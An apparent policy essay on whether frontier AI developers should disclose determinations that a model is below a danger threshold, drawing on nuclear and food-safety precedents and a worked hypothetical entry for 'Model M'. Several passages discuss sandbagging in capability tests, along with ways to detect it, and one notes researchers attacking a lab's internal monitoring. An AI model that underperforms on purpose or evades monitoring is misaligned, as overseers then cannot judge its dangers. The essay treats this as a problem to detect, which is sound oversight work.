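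Governments can't specify the required tests very well. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle rules, which require makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test the durability of the cables. An AI rule that named a particular set of 200 questions would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster.

In the models, a drug or bicycle company fears a bad result because customers will see it. An AI developer also fears one because its own framework may then require expensive safeguards, whether or not the result becomes public. A duty to disclose would therefore address only part of the problem.

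A duty to disclose is unlikely to make developers stop testing altogether, since their published frameworks commit them to it, as does the EU's Code of Practice if they have signed it. The duty would have a greater effect on tests that nobody requires. If one of Model M's testers thinks of an unusual prompt that might raise its score, a manager may decide it isn't worth trying because the developer would have to publish the result. If only negative determinations had to be disclosed, the developer could also avoid disclosure by making an exclusion decision instead. A duty to disclose therefore needs to cover exclusion decisions, and probably needs a duty to test alongside it.

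### Other ways to catch a wrong determination

Several other measures could catch a wrong determination or discourage a developer from making one.

| Measure | Where it does better than disclosure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Auditors can read dangerous material and test logs | An audit may check only whether the company followed its own framework |
| Government testing | The result doesn't depend on the developer's tests | Agencies can't test every model well, and may keep the results secret |
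| Liability for harm | Nobody has to read a report | A company couldn't pay for a catastrophe |
| Incident reports | They record real events, not predictions | They come too late to prevent the first disaster |
| Disclosure of positive findings only | Developers write fewer reports | Silence may mean a negative determination, an exclusion decision or no decision |

Audits are the most serious alternative to a duty to disclose. California has already passed two laws about them, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). One creates a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials, and the other requires anyone who audits AI to join a registry from 2029. Moses writes, "Nothing requires labs to be audited." That could change, because PYMNTS reported on December 8 in *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) that California lawmakers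 want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

Audits work better as a check on disclosure than as a substitute for it. An auditor inside the company could see a discarded test, which no reader of a system card could. But an audit is hardly less burdensome than disclosure, and the auditor would still need a written determination to audit. If the auditor's findings stayed secret, outsiders would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

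Government testing is the best remedy for weak testing by developers, because an agency can do its own elicitation, but it has similar limits. The current US process is voluntary and mostly secret, and an agency that tests a model for a few weeks may have less time with it than the developer's staff did.

In the economic models, liability can make disclosure rules unnecessary. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a company has to compensate everyone its product harms, however careful it was, customers needn't worry about the risk, so compulsory disclosure makes no difference. This depends on the company being able to pay. A company worth $1 trillion could cover about 7% of the losses from another pandemic like Covid-19, even if every shareholder lost everything. The pandemic's victims would also have to prove that the company's model had contributed to it, which would be difficult if the attacker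 had deleted their conversations with the model.

Incident reports would do little to guard against biological weapons, since the first serious incident might itself be catastrophic. They are more useful for cyberattacks, where small incidents often come before large ones.

Requiring developers to disclose only positive findings, such as "Model M is above the threshold", would limit disclosure to the models that matter most, but outsiders could not distinguish a careful finding that a model was below the threshold from a careless one. They could assume that all other models were below only if every developer tested every model against every threshold and obeyed the rule. Developers would also gain even more from finding a model below the threshold, because that would spare them the disclosure as well as the safeguards.

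A government could also set minimum standards and ban models that fail them. A researcher who has studied compulsory disclosure argues in an essay in The Regulatory Review that such standards, like disclosure, need good data, and that disclosure at least lets people besides the policymaker see problems with the data. The essay is about products in general, but the point applies well to AI, because a regulator setting a standard for Model M would first need to see how its developer had tested it.

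Independent tests and audits would do more than disclosure to catch sandbagging, but none of these measures makes disclosure redundant. The premise holds if it claims only that disclosure is cheaper, not that it would be enough.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Publishing a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. The questions might show which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and the model's correct answers might explain how to do them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants supported publishing general insights from risk models while keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This risk is a reason not to publish everything, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold Model M's score of 52% on 200 questions and the 60% line its developer had set.

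Trade secrets are a harder problem, because even a bare score could be useful to a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can warn the public about a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the developer has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. Developers with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. As a real example of how fast companies react to each other's progress, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough.

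The model implies that compulsory warnings could trigger more racing than voluntary ones. Suppose that 60% of developers with a dangerous finding are far ahead, and that a rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the developer is far ahead exceeds 40%. When warnings are compulsory, the rival puts that chance at 60% after a warning and always speeds up. When they are voluntary, the rival knows that developers who are far ahead tend to stay silent, so a warning lowers its estimate. It then speeds up only some of the time, unless developers gain a great deal from warning the public. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to set off a race.

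A negative determination suggests the opposite, that the developer isn't far ahead in that area. But if developers had to publish all their negative determinations, a missing one would reveal that a model had crossed the threshold, and a series of rising scores could reveal that one was about to. The effect on competition is therefore an argument against a public duty, though that effect is only a model's prediction so far. It better supports sending some details to an authority in confidence than disclosing nothing.

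### Legal exposure and small developers

If a developer publishes its doubts about whether a model falls below a danger threshold, opponents could later quote them in court. If the model contributed to an attack, the victims' lawyers would look for a sentence such as "Two of our biologists thought the test was too easy." The developer's own lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible, and its disclosures would go back to being boilerplate.

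California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a developer only from penalties under that law. Participants in the risk modeling workshop suggested "safe-harbor" arrangements, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses. A safe harbor could stop victims from using a candid statement as proof of fault but still let them sue over careless testing. If it also protected the testing, it would reduce the company's liability for carelessness in exchange for disclosure.

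The burden on small developers is a weak objection to existing laws. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) predicts that SB 53's duties for large developers will apply in practice to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose resources far exceed the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The objection would matter more if legislators extended the duties to any model with a dangerous ability, however little it cost to train. A start-up can't easily run an eight-week laboratory study, but if its model scores far below older models that others have tested thoroughly, a one-page comparison would probably be enough.

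Writing up a test is also much cheaper than running it. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that listing and explaining the safety claims in a research paper would take its authors several hours. A legal filing would take longer, since lawyers and executives would want to read it, but it would still cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

### Controlled disclosure and narrower claims

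In a May 2026 position paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to handle evidence that is too sensitive to publish. The paper is about submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, not model releases. But it covers claims that a model is "below a threshold of concern", and its rules could apply equally well to a system card.

The paper starts from what it calls an "evidential inversion". In most machine learning research, other people can rerun an experiment, and researchers expect more openness for more important claims. Claims about the safety of frontier models are among the most consequential in the field, yet outsiders can rarely reproduce them. The paper cites a 2025 index in which developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency.

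Under the proposal, researchers would list every safety claim and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and how uncertain the results are. They could make stronger or weaker claims depending on who could check the evidence. The table applies the proposal to Model M.

| Who can check the evidence | Example for Model M | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The questions are harmless, so the developer publishes them with the scoring rules | Model M is below the threshold |
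| Confidential reviewers | The questions concern dangerous pathogens, so the public gets a summary, the reasons for withholding the rest and a statement from the reviewers | Model M is below the threshold, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside the company | The developer considers the test too dangerous to show even to reviewers | The developer ran a test that it can't share, which doesn't support a claim about the threshold |

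The last row contains the paper's main idea, "right-scaling", which means reducing a claim to what the available evidence can support. A company may keep its evidence secret, but then it can't use that evidence to reassure people. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer has monitored its model for 90 days without an increase in incidents. If nobody can check this, it counts as "context, not a release-justifying warrant".

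Confidential review is a good answer to the objection about dangerous details because it avoids both publishing a recipe for a weapon and simply trusting the company. It also answers the complaint that companies would refuse to take part. According to the paper, if a company can't show its evidence even to confidential reviewers, that is "information about the claim, not a reason to exempt it from scrutiny".

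The first of the proposal's two weaknesses as a model for law is its limited capacity. The proposed panel would have five to seven reviewers from universities and government AI institutes, who would step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. It would review at most five papers in its trial year. Frontier developers release more models than that, often on short notice, so a legal version would need a much larger staff.

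The other weakness is that a company might lose nothing by narrowing its claim. A conference can reject a paper that claims too much, but a developer could delete the words "below the threshold" and release Model M anyway. For the idea to work in law, the safeguards would have to depend on the claim. If nobody outside the company could check the evidence, the developer would have to assume it couldn't rule out Model M's dangers and apply the safeguards as a precaution. This would be harsh if the test were too dangerous to show anyone. But the paper's own example of such evidence is a live test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and governments already employ people with the clearance to review that.

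### Who supports what

AI companies accept in principle that they should publish some of this evidence. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to "publicly release key information" about its evaluations, except for sensitive details, and OpenAI's promise to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision". The disagreement is mainly about whether a law should require publication, how much detail it should demand and who should check.

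That disagreement played out in California over SB 53. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called it a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill then also provided for third-party assessments, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. According to a later Assembly analysis, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the exemption for good-faith statements.

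Much of the criticism since then has been that disclosure is too weak, rather than too costly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether disclosure-centered regulation is adequate for catastrophic risk, and calls SB 53 foundational but limited. Singer and colleagues are more favorable. They think SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", but consider it a critical first step because lawmakers need evidence about AI's risks before they can write better rules.

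California legislators introduced several stronger bills on December 7, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses one of them, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, saying it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also endorses Josh Becker's SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research and could let the government cap how fast capabilities advance. He writes that he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier.

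## Publishing, registering or filing the determination

The developer of Model M could publish its whole case, make a short entry in a public register, file the case confidentially with an authority, or publish a summary with a statement from an outside reviewer who has read the rest.

| Form | Who can check what | What stays hidden | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the reasoning and repeat the harmless tests | Whatever the developer redacts | Redact heavily, or write too vaguely for anyone to test the argument |
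| Short public entry | Anyone can see that a decision exists, its date and who signed it | The evidence | Enter a bare verdict that rests on a weak test |
| Confidential filing | The authority can check whatever it receives | Everything, as far as the public is concerned | File a long document that officials have no time to read |
| Public summary with a reviewer's statement | Anyone can check the summary, and the reviewer can check the rest | Dangerous details and trade secrets | Pick a friendly reviewer, or allow too little time and access |

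A developer could also get around any of these by leaving out a test that went badly, unless the enforcer can see the developer's test logs.

In two older US systems, companies also make safety decisions about their own products. Nuclear plant operators have to write down their reasons and report them, while food companies do not have to disclose theirs.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant based on a detailed safety analysis. Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), the operator can then make some changes without approval. It needs approval if a change would alter the technical specifications in its license or meet any of eight criteria, such as whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of a known type of accident, make a new type possible, or depart from the method of calculation used in the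 analysis.

If none of this applies, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it didn't need approval. It must also send the NRC a report at least every 24 months with a summary of each evaluation. The NRC says the whole report is generally a few pages long.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives staff estimates that changes at each reactor go through about 475 quick screenings a year, of which about five lead to a full evaluation. A screening resembles an exclusion decision, and operators must document screenings too, in more detail when the change matters more for safety. There were about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year nationally, so companies can evidently keep short notes on a very large number of minor decisions.

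The NRC stopped reviewing the summaries in October 2016. It relies instead on inspectors, some based at the plants, who examine samples of the underlying records. Filing a summary that nobody reads does little good, but the duty to write an evaluation is still useful because an inspector can ask to see it. The same duty would be much less useful to an AI agency without inspectors.

The audit also found that the guidance didn't clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. One inspector with over ten years' experience had consulted the original rulemaking documents to find out what it meant. Anthropic's undefined phrase "significantly more capable" could cause the same trouble.

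The rule on methods is worth copying. In 1997, NRC staff concluded that an operator justifying a change had to apply one valid method of calculation to the plant both before and after the change, and couldn't compare results from two different methods. Likewise, if Model M scored 52% with one set of prompts and its successor, Model N, scored 50% with another, the scores would be weak evidence of which model is more capable.

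In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed loosening the rule as part of a large reform package. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also adopt new calculation methods without separate approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking such methods. The agency argues in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* that the current rule discourages operators from using better tools. AI developers could fairly make the same complaint about a rule that tied them to old tests, but no regulator has approved their programs for checking new ones.

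The nuclear rule also applies only to plants that a regulator has already approved, so it is a better precedent for the decision not to reassess Model N than for the original decision about Model M, which no authority had to approve.

### Food ingredients

A US food company normally needs the FDA's approval for a new additive, but not if the substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) for its intended use. The company can decide this for itself. Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026) explains that telling the FDA is voluntary.

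A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and put it on the market without showing anyone its evidence. Critics call this a "black box", according to Freyr Japan's *FDA GRAS Rule 2026* (2026). The scientific evidence behind a GRAS decision is supposed to be public already, but that doesn't help much if outsiders don't know that a company has made the decision or which studies it relied on. An unpublished decision that an AI model falls below a danger threshold creates the same problem.

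On August 11, 2026, the FDA proposed making GRAS notification compulsory. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told the agency in March 2025 to explore new rules, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) lists exceptions for substances that the FDA has already authorized or for which it has accepted a notice. For other ingredients already on the market, companies could send a shorter notice.

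The FDA's proposed GRAS rule would not require approval before sale, and comments are due by December 9, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification*, 2026). If the FDA adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have to comply about 20 months after it publishes the final version (Manatt, *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*, 2026). But Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) predicts debate over whether the FDA has the legal authority and staff to run the program, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) describes a court challenge as likely. Congress is also considering bills on the subject (Akin Gump, *A New Recipe for GRAS?*).

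Two features of the proposal would work badly for AI. First, a company could start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA and keep selling it during the review. That may be tolerable for food, which a company can recall, but not for a model whose weights are public. Second, the consequence for failing to notify is mild. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that the FDA would consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to review after they reach the market. An AI developer would have little to fear from this unless an agency regularly reviewed released models.

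### What the record should contain

The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed starting point for the contents of a record. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. These are the most useful ones for a negative determination:

- **Ruling out:** which scores would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and whether the developer chose them before the test.
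- **Model version:** whether testers used the version that the public gets, which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused.
- **Elicitation:** the prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts and limits on computing power.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs.
- **Falsification:** which results would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the developer registered them publicly or with a credible third party.
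- **Disagreement:** whether staff disagreed about the results, and what the company did about it.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a bad test and still get full marks, as long as readers could see that the test was bad.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many criteria each developer at least partly satisfied for its best-reported test.

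| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Seven of the criteria were not even partly met by any report. No report gave an example question, the full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the conclusion. Omitting those results is especially serious for negative determinations, because readers can't tell how close the model came to the opposite conclusion.

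Omissions like these can hide important information. Google's report compared Gemini's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the others. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. On a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 later scored 44% and o1 35%.

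The grades involve judgment, and all three graders had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to dispute the grades. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. The grades are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for late-2026 models.

STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined model cards and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A legal duty would need further criteria for red-teaming and uplift studies. *Frontier Lag* offers a newer checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting elicitation in any subject.

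### How much the reviewer can see

A reviewer's statement is not worth much if the reviewer had little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
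| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

A negative determination that lets a developer leave out safeguards belongs in the last row, because the release depends on the test results. AL3 access, unlike AL1, would also let the reviewer train the model on correct answers, which was the best way to expose sandbagging in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise.

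The time allowed for a review also matters. The institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, which Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and software that lets reviewers run tests without handling the model's weights. The reviewer's statement should give the level of access and the number of days, so that readers can judge how far to rely on it.

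### A sample entry

This is how a complete public entry for Model M might look. It combines a summary with a reviewer's statement.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Model M is below the biological-weapons threshold. We are releasing it without the extra safeguards. |
| Threshold | Framework version 2.1: the model can give a college-educated person without deep expertise a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. |
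| Version tested | The version we are releasing, with content filters off. We did not remove its training to refuse. |
| Rule registered in advance | We filed this rule with a government institute 42 days before release: Model M is below the threshold only if it scores under 60% on Test A and has no successes in Test B. |
| Test A | 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting, one run. 104 correct, or 52% (95% interval 45% to 59%). The model refused 30 questions, which we counted as wrong. |
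| Test B | 300 different harmless protocols, one attempt each. No successes and no refusals. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.0%. |
| Expert questioning | Three biologists questioned the model for a week and found nothing worrying. They did not try the same approach on a model known to have the ability. |
| Elicitation | The best of 12 prompts, step-by-step reasoning and web search. No extra training. |
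| Sandbagging check | We trained a copy of the model on correct answers to 20 questions from Test A and retested it on 150 others. It got two more right than before. We used only questions that Model M had answered. |
| Tests we started but did not use | A 40-question pilot, with 23 correct. We dropped it because the answer key contained errors. |
| Dissent | One of five evaluators wanted to repeat the refused questions on a version that doesn't refuse. The head of testing thought Test B made this unnecessary. |
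| Time to interpret results | Nine days. |
| Forecast | Better prompts could add five points to the Test A score within six months. |
| Withheld items | 45 questions on dangerous pathogens, including all 30 that the model refused, and the biologists' transcripts. |
| Reviewer's statement | The institute read the withheld items and confirmed the scores. It had AL1 access for five working days. |
| Signatory | The chief executive, three days before release. |
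| Events that reopen the decision | Anyone gets 60% or more on Test A, a new version or tool adds three points, the threshold changes, someone seriously misuses the model, or six months pass. |

The entry has a serious flaw, because a refusal doesn't show that Model M couldn't answer the question. Model M correctly answered 104 of the 170 questions it attempted, or 61%, which is above the 60% line. If it could also correctly answer 16 of the 30 it refused, its total would be 120 out of 200, and it would fail the developer's own rule. The confidence interval doesn't account for this problem, because it covers only random variation.

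The rest of the entry doesn't make up for the flaw. The sandbagging check left out the refused questions, and the reviewer confirmed the scores but couldn't retrain the model to stop it refusing. Test B is evidence in the developer's favor, because the model refused nothing and still failed every time. But the registered rule requires a pass on both tests, and the developer can't drop Test A after seeing the results.

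The developer hasn't yet shown what it said it would show, but that doesn't prove Model M is dangerous. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, and even a score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the ability. To settle the matter, the developer could repeat the 30 questions on a version of Model M that doesn't refuse. It should also retest that version on the other 170, in case removing the refusals has lowered its score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two tests, one OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them.

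SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that two leading models refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, and it corrected their scores for the refusals before comparing them with a new model's scores.

The reader found the flaw from the counts of 200 questions, 104 correct answers and 30 refusals, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. Excluding the refusals raises the score from 52% to 61%, above the 60% line. A register entry that gave only "52%, below the 60% line" would have concealed the problem. If the determination had been filed confidentially, the public would have had to hope that an official did the same calculation.

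### Models that stay inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) covers models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data. It includes models that the public can also use, because a model's role inside the company creates risks of its own.

They list 15 questions for developers to answer and give priority to four:

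1. How do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models in relevant areas, such as cyberattacks?
2. What safety measures apply to it?
3. Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The 15 questions do not cover whether the developer has determined that the model falls below a named threshold. A duty to disclose such determinations would require adding that question, because a developer could answer the existing 15 without revealing what it decided.

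Charnock and colleagues recommend a public report written in general terms, with sensitive details going to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. If little had changed, a report could mostly confirm the previous one. A fixed schedule makes sense for internal models because they can change continuously and have no release date to set a deadline.

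Outsiders can't test an internal model to check whether the report is accurate. The paper acknowledges this but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since a false record is risky for a company only if somebody can eventually compare it with the facts. Direct access would be a better safeguard, and some developers have already allowed it. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

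### When to make the entry

The record could begin before training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies state in advance how capable they expect a model to be, whether it will approach a threshold, who will test it, and how many weeks the testers will have. Companies should already have this information, but they may want to give some of it only to governments because rivals could use it to guess their release plans.

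Such a forecast would also help readers spot sandbagging or weak testing. If the developer had predicted that Model M would score about 70% on Test A and it scored 52%, the gap would need explaining. Training might have gone worse than planned, or the testers might have missed some of the model's abilities.

The developer should register its decision rule before running the tests and complete the entry before release. The 24-month interval for nuclear plants would be far too long, since a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

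An exclusion decision needs a much shorter entry. For Model N, the entry could read: "Model N scored 50% on Test A with the same prompts as Model M, which scored 52%. It had no new biological training data. We therefore did not assess it further. This decision relies on the entry for Model M." The developer could list trivial updates together every few months, with a line on each.

### Corrections and penalties

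A developer that finds a mistake should add a dated correction and leave the original entry visible. Suppose the retest shows that Model M can answer 19 of the 30 refused questions, and its other answers stay the same. Its score would rise to 123 out of 200, or 61.5%. In the correction, the developer would give the new score, withdraw the words "below the threshold" and state when the safeguards will start. The developer would also reopen the decision about Model N, which was based on the original entry.

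Anyone correcting a determination should repeat the original test where possible, because a score on a revised test can't show whether the old determination was right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its new results directly with scores in older system cards, since graders, datasets and other details change.

The law would also have to specify what a developer must do between the discovery of a flaw and the retest. For biological weapons, the developer should probably apply the safeguards in the meantime. Repeating a few hundred questions is quick, so the developer of a harmless model wouldn't bear the burden for long. If the developer has already published the weights, it can only warn people, which is a good reason to hold open models to a stricter standard before release.

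Penalties should differ for a missing entry, a false one and an honest mistake. The NRC can treat an operator's failure to do the required analysis, or to provide complete and accurate information, as a violation in its own right. An AI regulator could similarly act on a missing entry without proving that the model was dangerous. Fines may not deter a large developer, so a stronger rule would require the safeguards until the developer files a complete entry.

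A developer that promptly corrects an honest mistake should usually not be fined, because the threat of a fine would discourage it from looking for mistakes. But the developer of Model M would have trouble using that defense, since one of its own evaluators pointed out the problem with the refused questions before the release.
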